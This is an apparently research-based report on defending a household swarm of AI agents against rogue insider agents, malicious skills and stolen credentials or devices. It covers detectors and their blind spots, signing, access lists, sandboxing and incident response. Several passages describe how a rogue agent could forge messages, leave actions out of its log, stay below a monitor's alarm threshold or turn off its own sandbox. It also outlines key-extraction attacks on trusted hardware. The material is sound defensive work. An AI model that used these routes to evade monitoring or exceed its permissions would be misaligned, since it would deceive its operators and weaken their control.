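A single insider is more dangerous when it can infect other agents, because they start to do its work. Zhou and colleagues placed attack agents in groups that discussed questions from CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers rose from 36% after one round to 50% after two and 59% after three. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the share rose from 50% to 79%.

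The increase was smaller in larger groups, from 15% to 21% with 20 agents and from 13% to 17% with 50. It also depended on the attack and the model. When attackers fed the agents misleading tool results, the share rose from 38% to 68% with GPT-4o-mini but fell slightly, from 18% to 14%, with Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B, the larger model, was more susceptible than GPT-4o-mini to another kind of attack.

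Removing an attacker after it has acted may not be enough. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the attack agents act for one round before introducing a defence. A defence that dealt only with the attackers did worse than one that also corrected the infected agents. An operator who has just disconnected Percy would therefore also need to check what Rupert and Jeeves have accepted from Percy, including anything they saved to memory.

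### What a detector can observe

Researchers have built detectors that look for rogue agents in agents' messages, the spread of influence between agents, and the models' internal activity.

The simplest way to detect a rogue agent is to have a monitor read the conversation. Ju and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of each debate and asked it to find the insider. This monitor identified their trained insider in 13% of debates, compared with 59% when the insider used the strongest earlier attack. It also named an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. An operator who disconnected whichever agent the monitor named would therefore often remove an honest one. In 68.5% of the attacked debates, the honest majority chose the insider's answer and the monitor failed to identify the insider.

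INFA-Guard, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, combines the messages with a map of who writes to whom. It works in four steps.

1. It converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and records how they change from round to round.
2. A neural network compares each agent with its neighbours and estimates two probabilities, one that the agent is an attacker and one that it is infected.
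3. The system checks whether the result is plausible. An infected agent must have received the false claim from someone, so if it has no suspicious neighbour, the system either clears it or looks for a missed attacker nearby.
4. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of an honest agent, and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected ones.

With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard held the share of misled agents on CSQA to 23% after three rounds, compared with 59% without a defence. It reduced the share from 68% to 2% for attacks through tools, and from 38% to 6% for attacks through poisoned memory. These figures measure how well the group recovered, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the system identified the right agent or flagged an honest one.

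The third step would add little in the household if all three agents could write to one another, because every agent would be a neighbour of every other. Replacing an agent is also harder when agents have different machines. A copy of Rupert can answer a quiz question in Percy's place, but it can't leave the house with the phone.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to trace an attack back to its source. It first gives every agent's reply in every round a quick risk score. A small language model then starts from the three riskiest replies, follows their connections to other replies, and examines the messages, memory and tool results behind them. A larger model decides which of these contain harmful material and where that material came from. The system then corrects the source and has the affected agents repeat their later steps.

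In groups with random connections, PropGuard reduced the share of misled agents from 45% to 18% on CSQA and from 48% to 7% for attacks through tools. In one example, the initial scores flagged only honest agents that had been influenced, but the system traced the connections back and found every true attacker, along with one honest agent it mistook for a source. Yan and colleagues measured how well the system found sources and describe its coverage as high, but they report no false-alarm rate for groups without an attack.

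Yan and colleagues also tested INFA-Guard, with the same model and types of attack. Attacks through tools still misled 18% of agents, compared with the 2% its developers reported. The runs were not identical, since these attacks misled 48% of undefended agents in one study and 68% in the other. Even so, the gap is large enough that an operator shouldn't expect either paper's figures to hold for a different swarm.

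Correcting the source and repeating the later steps works for a discussion, which produces only an answer, but it can't undo a physical action. If Percy persuades Jeeves to unlock a door, someone may already have come in by the time the system has Jeeves reconsider.

The third approach monitors a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it produces a reply. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, which uses a reference pattern averaged from the activations in honest runs. During use, AcMAS compares each new reply's activations with this pattern and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set threshold. It can then shift the agent's activations back towards the reference and generate the reply again, so the agent can keep working instead of being removed.

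Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on hostile prompts disguised as ordinary ones, misleading tool results and poisoned memory. Its F1 score was 0.92 to 0.95, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. It performed almost as well when agents worked at their own pace as when they took turns in fixed rounds, which matters for a swarm like the household's, where messages arrive at any time. Without fixed rounds, the score of G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that relies on the network of messages, fell from 0.74 to 0.46 on CSQA, and its false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 45%. AcMAS also remained accurate in groups of 8 to 80 agents.

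As with the skill scanners, most alarms would be false if rogue replies are rare. If one reply in a hundred were compromised, and the detector caught 95% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in six would be genuine. A false alarm does less harm when it triggers automatic correction than when it disconnects the agent, though correction still interferes with an honest agent's reply.

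AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models don't usually provide. The household's operator could use it with an open model on a local machine, but not with Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.2. The reference pattern also has to come from honest behaviour. If a model had a hidden aim from the start, its reference runs might already include the activity that AcMAS should flag. Xu and colleagues tested agents that an attacker had compromised from outside, so it is unknown how AcMAS would handle a model with a hidden aim.

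| Detector | What it observes | Main result | False alarms | Insider that adapts to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor (Ju and colleagues) | Messages | Identified the trained insider in 13% of debates | Named someone in 20.5% of debates without an attack | Not tested |
| INFA-Guard | Messages and their changes across the network | Misled agents on CSQA fell from 59% to 23% | Not reported | Not tested |
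| PropGuard | Spread through messages, memory and tools | Misled agents on CSQA fell from 45% to 18% | No rate for groups without an attack | Not tested |
| AcMAS | Activations inside the model | F1 of 0.92 to 0.95 | 4% to 7% | Not tested; its developers call this an open problem |

The last column shows the most serious gap, because an insider can learn. The transcript monitor detected the strongest earlier attacker in most debates but missed the new one in seven out of eight, even though Ju and colleagues had not retrained the insider against any defence. An attacker who could practise against a detector would probably do better. Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who shifts an agent's activations so gradually that the reference pattern moves with them. They expect this to be difficult, since every step has to stay below the alarm threshold. They suggest updating the reference only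 with replies that the detector has classified as normal, but an attacker who stays below the threshold would pass that check too.

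## Signatures, access lists and isolation

An operator who can't reliably detect a rogue agent can still limit what every agent and skill can do. Zhan and colleagues call for securing the message channel with signing keys for each agent, protection against replayed messages, and access lists for each topic. They describe these techniques as well understood but did not build or test any of them, so the argument for each is based on how it works.

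### What a signed command has to cover

A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for a new or altered message. The signature protects only the fields it covers, and a command's signature must cover at least five.

| Signed field | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|
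| Sender | Put another agent's name on a genuine order |
| Topic | Copy an order meant for Percy into Jeeves's inbox |
| Content | Change "off" to "on" |
| Time | Hold back an undelivered order and deliver it days later |
| Single-use number | Deliver the same order twice within the time limit |

The household's envelope already contains the sender's name, the content and the time. The topic is outside the envelope, so the sender has to copy it in. The envelope's existing identifier links related messages, so several may share it, and it can't also serve as the single-use number.

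Before Jeeves acts on a command, ordinary code in its message client should make these checks in order:

1. Confirm that every required field is present and that the message is not too large.
2. Find the key that the operator registered for the named sender. Refuse the message if there is no key or the operator has revoked it. The key has to come from Jeeves's own list, never from the message.
3. Verify the signature.
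4. Compare the signed topic with the topic on which the message arrived.
5. Compare the signed time with Jeeves's clock, and refuse a message that is too old or too far ahead.
6. Look for the single-use number among those already used. Refuse a repeat, and save a new number before doing anything else.
7. Check whether this sender may give this order.

The language model should read the message only after these steps. If Jeeves saved numbers before it verified signatures, an attacker could fill its memory with junk. Early checks also keep crude forgeries out of the model's context, which might have prevented Rupert's refusal to obey its operator after the forgery tests, though nobody has tested this.

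The time limit determines how long Jeeves has to remember each number. If Jeeves accepts times up to *W* seconds either side of its own clock, a message dated *W* seconds ahead stays acceptable for 2*W* seconds. With a limit of one minute, Jeeves has to keep each number for two minutes. It also has to save the numbers to disk or refuse all orders for two minutes after a restart. Otherwise, a replayed order could succeed while Jeeves's memory is empty.

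A short limit can make a phone refuse orders delayed by a lost connection. When Zhan and colleagues switched off Percy's Wi-Fi, Percy took 35.7 seconds to become reachable again over a USB link. With a 30-second limit, Percy would refuse an order that had waited throughout the outage. The researchers expect a phone that switches to mobile data to recover faster. The operator could also set different limits, such as a few seconds for a door command and several minutes for a status request.

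Replay protection requires keeping clocks accurate, because other nodes will refuse orders from a node whose clock is wrong. It also conflicts with MQTT's wills, because a client writes its will when it connects, and the signed time will usually be too old when the broker publishes it. An agent could still use a will to announce that it has gone offline, provided that other agents never treat a will as a command.

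Encrypting the connection doesn't replace these checks. TLS 1.3 even has an optional mode that lets a returning client send data immediately, and González-Escarpeta and colleagues note that this mode carries a risk of replay. Operators can leave the mode off.

### A shared secret or separate keys

The simplest way to authenticate messages is HMAC, which combines a message *m* with a secret *K* to produce a short tag:

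*t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*).

The receiver recomputes the tag from the message and its own copy of *K*, then compares it with the tag it received. HMAC is fast and keeps out clients that don't have the secret, but anyone who can check a tag can also create one. If all three agents share *K*, Percy can forge a valid order from Rupert, and a skill that steals the secret from one machine can impersonate any agent in the swarm.

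If each pair of agents had its own secret, Percy could no longer forge an order from Rupert to Jeeves. A swarm of *n* agents would then need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 secrets, which is three for the original household and ten for the five-agent version. But Jeeves could still forge an order from Rupert to itself, so it couldn't prove to anyone else that a real order came from Rupert. Such proof matters in an investigation and in the Byzantine protocols that rely on agents showing each other contradictory signed orders.

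With a key pair, an agent signs messages with a private key and the others check the signatures with the matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so the operator can copy it to every node. Rupert's signature shows that the signer had access to Rupert's private key, so Percy and Jeeves can't forge it without that access. The household needs only one pair per agent, but the operator has to install the right public keys and replace them when they change.

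Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* gives similar advice. It warns against using one key for all agents, and against relying on an encrypted connection once messages pass through a queue or event bus. It recommends separate keys for each *trust zone*, a part of the system whose members trust one another. If Rupert and Percy shared a zone's key, a signature would show only that one of them had sent the message. An operator who wants to trace a rogue agent therefore needs a separate key for each agent.

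AWS says an authenticated, encrypted connection is typically enough for direct messages inside one trust zone. The household doesn't fit this exception well because its messages pass through a broker and any of its agents might load a malicious skill.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that the broker verify the signatures. This would stop a forgery before it reached any agent, and the operator would have to update only one list of keys. Since MQTT treats message contents as opaque, the broker would need an add-on to do this. Agents would also have to trust the broker's checks. They could avoid this by verifying the signatures themselves, but the operator would then have to maintain a key list on every node.

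### An access list for three agents

An access list should deny everything by default and allow only what each client needs. A list for the household could have five accounts: one for each agent, one for the program that passes commands to the devices, and one for the relay that shows messages to a person on Telegram.

| Topic | Rupert | Percy | Jeeves | Device bridge | Telegram relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
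| Rupert's inbox | Read | Write | Write | None | Read |
| Percy's inbox | Write | Read | None | None | Read |
| Jeeves's inbox | Write | None | Read | None | Read |
| Safety-critical device commands | None | None | Write | Read | Read |

Nobody else may read or write anything, and no agent may use a wildcard to subscribe to all topics. The list has no mirror topic because a forged order can bypass such a topic. A relay that reads the inboxes directly would receive the forgery too, but it would also have access to every conversation in the house, so the operator should not run it on any machine that runs skills.

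Percy and Jeeves can both write to Rupert's inbox, so either could still use the other's name. The operator can fix this with a separate topic for each ordered pair of sender and receiver. Only Percy's account could then write to the topic for messages from Percy to Rupert, and Rupert would take the sender's identity from the topic instead of the envelope. The household would need four such topics under the rules in the table. If every agent could write to every other, *n* agents would need *n*(*n* − 1) topics, or 20 for a swarm of five.

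The access list also blocks some useful functions. Percy can't ask Jeeves to switch on a lamp and has to go through Rupert, so the phone loses control of the lights whenever Rupert is down. Each new agent needs an account and a set of rules, and an operator in a hurry may grant too much access.

The next table compares the measures against the four hostile messages in Zhan and colleagues' tests. In this comparison, the attacker has Percy's broker password but no signing key, and the broker enforces the access list above.

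| Hostile message | Signatures alone | Signatures with replay checks | Access list alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sender | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped at Jeeves's inbox, not at Rupert's |
| False sender | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped at Jeeves's inbox, not at Rupert's |
| Replay of an earlier order | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped at Jeeves's inbox, not at Rupert's |
| Direct order to a safety-critical topic | Stopped if the device bridge checks signatures | Stopped if the device bridge checks both | Stopped |

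Signatures alone don't stop a replay, because the copied message still has a valid signature. Replay checks depend on signatures, since an attacker could otherwise give the copy a new time and number. Access lists keep a client from reading other agents' messages, which signatures can't do.

### When a skill has the agent's key

These measures work well against a client that has no key of its own. But a skill's script usually runs with the agent's permissions and may be able to read the private key as easily as the broker password. It can then sign as that agent from any machine until the operator revokes the key. The skill's text can also prompt the agent to send a message, which the agent's own software will sign. In both cases, the message will pass every check that Jeeves makes.

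An operator can prevent an agent's signing key from being stolen by keeping it in a separate process, under a different user account. The agent sends this signing service a message and gets back a signature without handling the key. AWS recommends a similar arrangement with its cloud key service, where agents request signatures over the network. With a local service, the household's lights would not depend on the internet connection.

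A malicious skill could still request signatures, so the signing service needs its own rules. It could refuse to sign an unlock order from Percy, limit how many orders Rupert may send in a minute, or ask the operator to confirm an unusual one. It should also add the time and the single-use number itself. Otherwise, a skill could collect signatures for orders dated next week, and those orders could be used after the operator had removed the skill. AWS advises raising an alarm when an agent that should only verify messages starts signing, or when the number of signatures suddenly rises.

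The operator can keep a script away from the key, the signing service and the agent's files by running it under a separate account or in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system and network. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a default container profile with no network connection, a read-only system and an unprivileged user. A script in such a container could calculate the time of sunset but could not contact the broker. The operator has to turn on the container, because by default commands run on the gateway's own machine without the user's approval.

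A skill that downloads the weather forecast needs a network connection. The operator can restrict it to a list of permitted destinations that includes the weather service but not the broker. Such a list would also have blocked ClawSwarm's half-hourly check-in. For a text-only skill, the list has to apply to the agent as well, because the agent fetches the web page for it. The agent can then no longer browse the web freely.

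| Measure | What a malicious skill can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a separate process | Request signatures while it is installed | Another service to maintain; if it fails, agents can't send orders |
| Limits on each action | Anything within the limits | New rules for each device or task; delays when a person has to confirm |
| Separate account or container | Steer the agent through the skill's text | Skills that need the user's files or devices fail until the operator grants access |
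| Permitted network destinations | Misuse a permitted service | Downloads fail; the list needs updating when services change address |

Niu and colleagues provide some evidence on isolation from 406 attack tasks run on three related agent platforms with five language models. The tasks covered malicious skills, tampered memory, leaked credentials and hostile documents. On average, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 51.7% on NemoClaw, which separates the gateway from the process that runs tools. The separation made little difference because NemoClaw did not also check what each operation was allowed to do.

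SeClaw, a security-focused version of OpenClaw, reduced the average attack success rate to 34.9%. For attacks through skills and plug-ins, the rate fell from 68.0% to 24.8%. Much of this improvement came from removing features. Attacks that used a malicious plug-in always succeeded on the other two platforms, with every model, and never succeeded on SeClaw. SeClaw does not load plug-ins bundled with skills, so its users also lose the legitimate ones.

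Stricter platforms did not help every model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that Percy uses, attacks through hostile documents succeeded 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues attribute the increase to SeClaw's structured tool calls, whose required fields the model filled with real credentials. An operator should therefore test a platform with the model that will run on it. None of the tasks tested whether a skill could send forged or unwanted orders through a message broker.

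The agent must also be unable to turn off its own restrictions. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that before version 2026.4.20 an agent could change protected settings, including the sandbox policy and which plug-ins were active. A later fix replaced OpenClaw's list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones, on the principle that the model "is not a trusted principal" (OSV, 2026). OpenClaw's settings also let users disable both sandboxing and signature checks on plug-ins, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming OpenClaw*.

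### Wactorz, a working example

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that combines several of these measures. A user asks in plain language for an automation, and a language model writes Python code for new long-running agents. The agents coordinate through a Mosquitto broker and can move between a main machine and smaller nodes such as a Raspberry Pi. In the demonstration, one agent detects people on a camera and another switches on a lamp.

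The main machine signs its commands to the nodes. Each node has its own broker account, an access list limits that account, and TLS encrypts the connection. The main machine accepts a node's replies and status signals only from that node, so a compromised node can't answer for another. When an agent leaves a node, the main machine restarts the agent from its own copy of the program, never from code the node sends back.

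Operators can confine agents written by a model to a *sandbox node*, a container that holds none of the main machine's credentials and can reach only the broker. A hostile agent there can't upload files directly to an outside server. But unlike an agent in OpenClaw's container, which has no network, it is connected to the swarm channel that it might attack. The broker's access list determines how much harm it can do.

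The accounts also belong to nodes, not agents, so the broker can't use them to distinguish two agents on the same node. Kasnesis and colleagues describe signatures on commands to nodes, but they don't describe signatures on the readings that agents exchange or any protection against replay. A client with permission to write to the person-detection topic could presumably switch on the lamp by reporting someone who isn't there.

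Kasnesis and colleagues also acknowledge that all agents in one process share the same privileges, with no isolation between them. Before new code runs, a checker looks for forbidden operations such as shell commands, but they note that it "is not a sandbox". Code can hide a forbidden name in a variable, or delete files through a module that the checker permits. Real isolation requires running the agent on the sandbox node or a separate machine.

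The restrictions limit what users can do and add work. Agents on a node can't call a language model, and every node needs an upgrade when the main machine moves to a new release series. Some trained models can be sent to a node but not back, because loading them could run code on the main machine. An operator has to approve software packages that are not on an allowed list.

Kasnesis and colleagues report only one run of one demonstration and no security measurements. Wactorz therefore shows that a small MQTT system can include signed commands, separate accounts and a sandbox, but not how well these protections withstand an attack.

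### The trusted operator and the OWASP list

OpenClaw's official guidance, *Security trust model*, treats each gateway as one trust boundary, for a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, and the project doesn't count this as a vulnerability. It advises people who distrust one another to use separate gateways, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

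The guidance also lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that the gateway's login is insecure unless every message is signed. Dismissing that idea is reasonable when one owner connects directly to one gateway. It isn't reasonable in the household, where a login identifies an agent to the broker but not to the other agents.

A malicious skill also weakens the assumption of a trusted operator, because a trustworthy operator may still install it. OpenClaw acknowledges part of this problem and recommends assuming that someone can manipulate the model and limiting the damage they could do. It describes its approval prompts as guardrails that don't isolate hostile users from each other. Its security audit includes checks for plug-ins and skills. For a household where one person runs everything, the default settings give up protection against insiders for convenience.

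OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of software risks, treats skills, messages and rogue agents as separate problems. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce ten entries, three of which closely match the attacks on a swarm:

- *Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (ASI04) covers compromised components, which according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* include tools, prompts, plug-ins and agents. Isolation and permitted destinations limit the harm that such a component can do.
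- *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* (ASI07) covers messages that an attacker forges, intercepts or alters. Microsoft attributes these attacks to weak authentication or integrity checks, which signatures and access lists address.
- *Rogue Agents* (ASI10) covers agents that cause harm because they have drifted from their purpose or an attacker has compromised them. A summary by the security company Aikido lists sandboxing, monitoring of behaviour and kill switches among the remedies.

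One compromised skill can fall under all three entries because it arrives through the supply chain, may forge messages, and can turn the agent that loaded it against the group. An operator who works through the list one entry at a time could sign every message and still leave the signing key where the skill can read it.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say real incidents shaped the list. Their announcement names an example for the supply-chain entry and another for the rogue-agent entry, but none for the entry on messages between agents. This fits the lack of any public case of a skill connecting its own client to its victim's swarm.

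### Finding and removing an insider

A household broker has few legitimate clients, so unknown ones are easier to find. The operator can list the expected accounts, client identifiers and machines, then check the broker's connection log against them. Warning signs include a new identifier, Percy's account connecting from the Mac mini, two clients that keep disconnecting each other, and repeated attempts to use forbidden topics. A refused signature is also worth checking, though a wrong clock or an outdated key can also cause one.

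The connection log won't reveal a skill that sends its messages through the agent's own client. To find one, the operator needs the signing service's record of each agent's signing requests, along with the agent's transcripts. Rogue-behaviour detectors might help the operator choose which messages to examine, but they also raise false alarms. A copy of the logs belongs on a machine that runs no skills, because a script with the user's permissions may be able to alter the originals. OpenClaw keeps its log in a temporary folder by default, and many systems clear such folders when they restart.

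Once the operator suspects a particular agent, the order of the next steps matters. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends stopping the gateway and closing outside access, then replacing credentials, checking logs and recent plug-in changes, and collecting evidence. But stopping the gateway may not stop a client that a skill started in the background. If that client is still running when the operator changes the broker password, it may read the new one. The operator can avoid this by first disconnecting the machine from the network and then creating the new credentials on a different machine.

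The operator then has to revoke the agent's key wherever other agents or the broker check signatures. An agent that is offline during the change may still accept the old key when it returns, so it should fetch the current list before accepting any orders. The operator should also delete the compromised agent's broker account and close any open connection, because changing a password doesn't necessarily disconnect a logged-in client. Removing the account's permission to publish before disconnecting it prevents the broker from sending the client's will message. The operator also needs to clear stored sessions and retained messages.

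Someone who has stolen a key can write any date on a message, so a signature dated before the theft doesn't prove the message is genuine. A record of when each message reached the broker, kept on a machine the thief can't alter, helps separate genuine messages sent before the theft from backdated forgeries.

Credentials that expire quickly make revocation less urgent. On the temporary cloud machines that OpenClaw can use for coding tasks, credentials last ten minutes and the machines hold no permanent keys to other services. A household could use short-lived signing keys too, but an agent that couldn't reach the issuing service would soon be unable to send orders. Expiry also doesn't stop a compromised skill that is still installed and can obtain the next key.

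Niu and colleagues' results are a good reason to reinstall after an attack, a step that OpenClaw's incident instructions don't include. Even SeClaw's memory checks and rollback reduced the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. After an attack by a skill with full user privileges, the safest course is to erase the affected account, or the whole machine if the skill might have gained administrator rights. The operator can then install the agent software from a trusted source, create new keys, and add back only reviewed versions of the skills the agent needs.

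The operator would have to read the old memory and copy over individual facts, such as the names of the rooms, leaving out any instructions about how the agent should behave, rather than restore it in full. This is slow if the assistant has months of notes, and some of its learned habits will be lost. The other agents' memories need a shorter version of the same review.

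## How insiders compare with outsiders who hold credentials or a node

Reinstalling a machine removes a malicious skill, but it doesn't stop an outsider who has copied the broker password or stolen Percy's phone. Zhan and colleagues include both outsiders in their threat model. Insiders already have access, but whether that makes them more dangerous than these outsiders depends on how many homes share the broker, what each credential permits and which machine an outsider can get hold of.

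### The DJI Romo case

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to The Verge's report, which Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reproduces, he used the coding agent Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted his own vacuum's token, the key that proves a user may access that device. When he connected with a client he had built, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded.

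Azdoufal repeated this for a reporter. Within nine minutes his laptop had catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected over 100,000 messages. Including DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, the total was more than 10,000 devices. With only the serial number of a vacuum another journalist was reviewing, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

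DJI's broker checked that the token was valid but not which topics its holder was allowed to read. DroneXL (2026) reports that any authenticated client could use wildcards to subscribe to every device's messages. DJI called the fault a "backend permission validation issue" and stressed that the connections had always used TLS. As with the household's broker, encryption did not protect against a client that the broker had accepted.

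The evidence that he could control other people's vacuums is weaker. Azdoufal says he could steer them and use their cameras and microphones, and that he tested this with a friend. DJI had already blocked that access by the time the reporter watched, so the demonstration confirmed only that he could read other people's data. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

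Zhan and colleagues cite the case as an example of compromised credentials, but nobody had stolen the token. Lichtenberg (2026) also reports that the token was meant to prove that Azdoufal owned his own device. He was close to an insider for DJI, as a customer who exceeded his rights, but a stranger to the other owners. A thief with the same token would have had the same access. The case therefore shows how much access one valid credential can give, but not how hard it is to steal one.

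Azdoufal later found a similar fault in cameras and baby monitors from Meari, a company whose platform serves more than 300 brands. PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that he extracted a single key from an Android app and found he could reach 1.1 million cameras. According to Forkast, Meari's broker also did not restrict which devices' messages a client could subscribe to. An attacker would have needed only to download the app, not to own a camera.

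The household's broker is much harder to reach. A thief with the password would also need access to the private Tailscale network, and would find only one family's agents there.

### What a stolen phone gives away

Percy's phone stores the broker password and belongs to the private network, so a thief who can use the phone doesn't need to break into the broker or the network. The phone also holds Percy's memory and any accounts Percy uses.

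Disk encryption protects these files while the phone is off and, after a restart, until someone unlocks it. It does much less while an agent is running, because the agent needs its files decrypted. A Mac mini or small server has the same problem. If its disk is encrypted, someone may also have to type a password after every power cut, which gives the owner of an always-on agent a reason to leave encryption off.

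*Secure boot* checks the software that starts a device, so that a thief can't load an altered system to get at the disk. It depends on the start-up code being sound. Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, used a flaw in the secure boot software for MediaTek processors to break the protection on a Nothing CMF Phone 1. The attack ran from a laptop over USB and took 45 seconds, without starting Android. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the team recovered the phone's PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted the secret phrases for several wallets. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds*, the attack extracts the disk encryption keys before the operating system loads. It would also expose a broker password kept in an ordinary file on such a phone.

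The USB debugging port may give a thief another way in. Android normally requires the user to approve a new computer before it accepts debugging commands, so a locked phone has some protection unless the thief also has a computer that the owner approved earlier. Darcy, the second phone agent in Zhan and colleagues' larger swarm, uses debugging commands to operate apps that control devices with no other interface. Someone with the same access could operate those devices without sending a message through the broker.

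A *hardware-held key* stays inside a protected part of the processor, which signs messages on request. A thief can't copy the key to another machine but may be able to request signatures while the device is running and unlocked. This makes the theft easier to end, because once the operator revokes the key, there are no copies elsewhere to track down, although the thief still has any password or file they copied.

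Losing the Mac mini is worse than losing Percy's phone because the Mac mini runs the broker. Segarra, Delgado-Gonzalo and Schiavoni (2020), in *MQT-TZ*, point out that a broker handles messages in readable form even when TLS protects every connection to it. An attacker who controls the machine can therefore read and alter every message. Their modified version of Mosquitto keeps the clients' keys in TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors, and decrypts message contents only there. They assume that nobody extracts the keys from the clients. Their prototype ran without secure boot, which its Raspberry Pi boards did not support.

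### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Server processors offer a stronger form of hardware protection called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). It encrypts a program's memory to hide it from the machine's operating system, and it can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, of what software is running. Someone who rents a server for an agent could use a TEE to keep the agent's keys from the server's owner.

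In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke this protection on recent Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

1. The attacker inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic.
2. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attacker can compile a dictionary of encrypted values.
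3. While the processor signs something, the attacker matches the values it reads against the dictionary and works out the secret key.

With an Intel attestation key, the researchers could make an unprotected program pass as a protected one. They also attacked a node of Secret, a blockchain network whose members all share one master key, and used a key taken from that node to get the master key. Although each node had hardware protection, compromising one was enough to expose the whole network.

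Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attack requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner has but a thief with brief access to the machine probably doesn't. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres are more resistant because someone has to install the device on the machine. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. A swarm that lets strangers contribute nodes is the most exposed, because a node's owner controls the machine and its kernel and has plenty of time to carry out the attack.

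Some attacks on protected keys don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips that extracts the root secret behind a chip's attestation key.

Attackers with physical access to a cheap sensor can sometimes recover its encryption keys. González-Escarpeta and colleagues cite notices from Espressif about such attacks on its ESP32 chips, which are common in home-made devices. One attack briefly disturbs the chip's voltage. Their review recommends a different key for each device, so that a thief who opens one sensor can't impersonate the rest.

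### Thirty-five seconds without contact

The first sign of a stolen phone may be that it stops responding, but this also happens whenever Percy loses its Wi-Fi. Zhan and colleagues sent Percy a signal every half second while forcing it to switch from Wi-Fi to a USB debugging link. It didn't reply for 35.7 seconds, and the phone spent 33.6 of those restoring its network connection, including the private Tailscale tunnel.

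To time MQTT alone, they used a firewall to block and unblock the connection to the broker 50 times. The client reconnected in 9.3 milliseconds on average, however long the block lasted. Faster messaging software would therefore hardly shorten the gap, so Percy needs a quicker way to change networks.

The researchers call their figure a "conservative upper bound" because the debugging link is a developer's tool and mobile data would probably take over sooner. This is reasonable for an accidental loss of Wi-Fi, although they report only one end-to-end time and did not test mobile data. A thief can keep the phone offline indefinitely, so the bound does not apply to a deliberate outage.

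During the gap, Percy can't receive orders, send its log or answer a monitor. It also can't give Rupert orders, because its messages go through the broker. The danger comes from what Percy did just before the outage, because the log entry for it arrives more than 35 seconds late, and from anything the phone controls directly. For example, if Darcy's phone lost its connection while one of its apps was controlling a device over Bluetooth, the device could keep moving while nobody could monitor the agent.

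Someone with the phone can cause the gap by switching off Wi-Fi. Someone outside the house might cause it by jamming the signal, but would gain little without another way to act. A credential holder could use the outage to take over Percy's stored session. A skill on the phone could cause the gap only if it had permission to change the network settings. A rogue Percy needs no outage, because it can leave an action out of its log.

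Zhan and colleagues suggest postponing safety-critical actions while the network is unstable. That would close part of the gap, but it would also let a jammer block a genuine order to lock the door.

### Four attackers with one shared password

The table compares the attackers on a broker where every client uses the same password and no access list applies. **M** marks an entry based on a measurement or a documented case, sometimes from another system, and **R** marks one based on reasoning.

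| | Skill-installed client | Rogue agent | Credential holder | Node holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Publish a skill that someone installs (M) | Compromise a member agent, or wait for one to go wrong (R) | Obtain one valid credential (M) and a route to the broker (R) | Take a device (R) and get past its protection (M) |
| Swarms reached at once | Every swarm that installs the skill (R) | One (R) | Every home on the broker (M) | Every home on the broker (R) |
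| Can read | All topics (R); the host's files (M) | All topics; its own files (R) | All topics (M) | All topics (R); the device's storage (M) |
| Can forge | Any agent's messages (M) | Any agent's messages (R) | Any agent's messages (M) | Any agent's messages (R) |
| Can actuate | Whatever obeys a forged order (R); the host's tools (M) | Whatever obeys a forged order; its own tools (R) | Whatever obeys a forged order (R) | Whatever obeys a forged order; the device's own apps (R) |
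| Traces left | Files and a process on the host; an extra connection from a known address (R) | Ordinary traffic from its usual client (R) | A connection from an unfamiliar address (R) | A missing device (R); a gap in contact (M) |
| Ease of removal | Hard: clean the host, then change every node's password (R) | Hard: repair the agent, then change every node's password (R) | Moderate: change every node's password (R) | Moderate: change every node's password and expel the device (R) |

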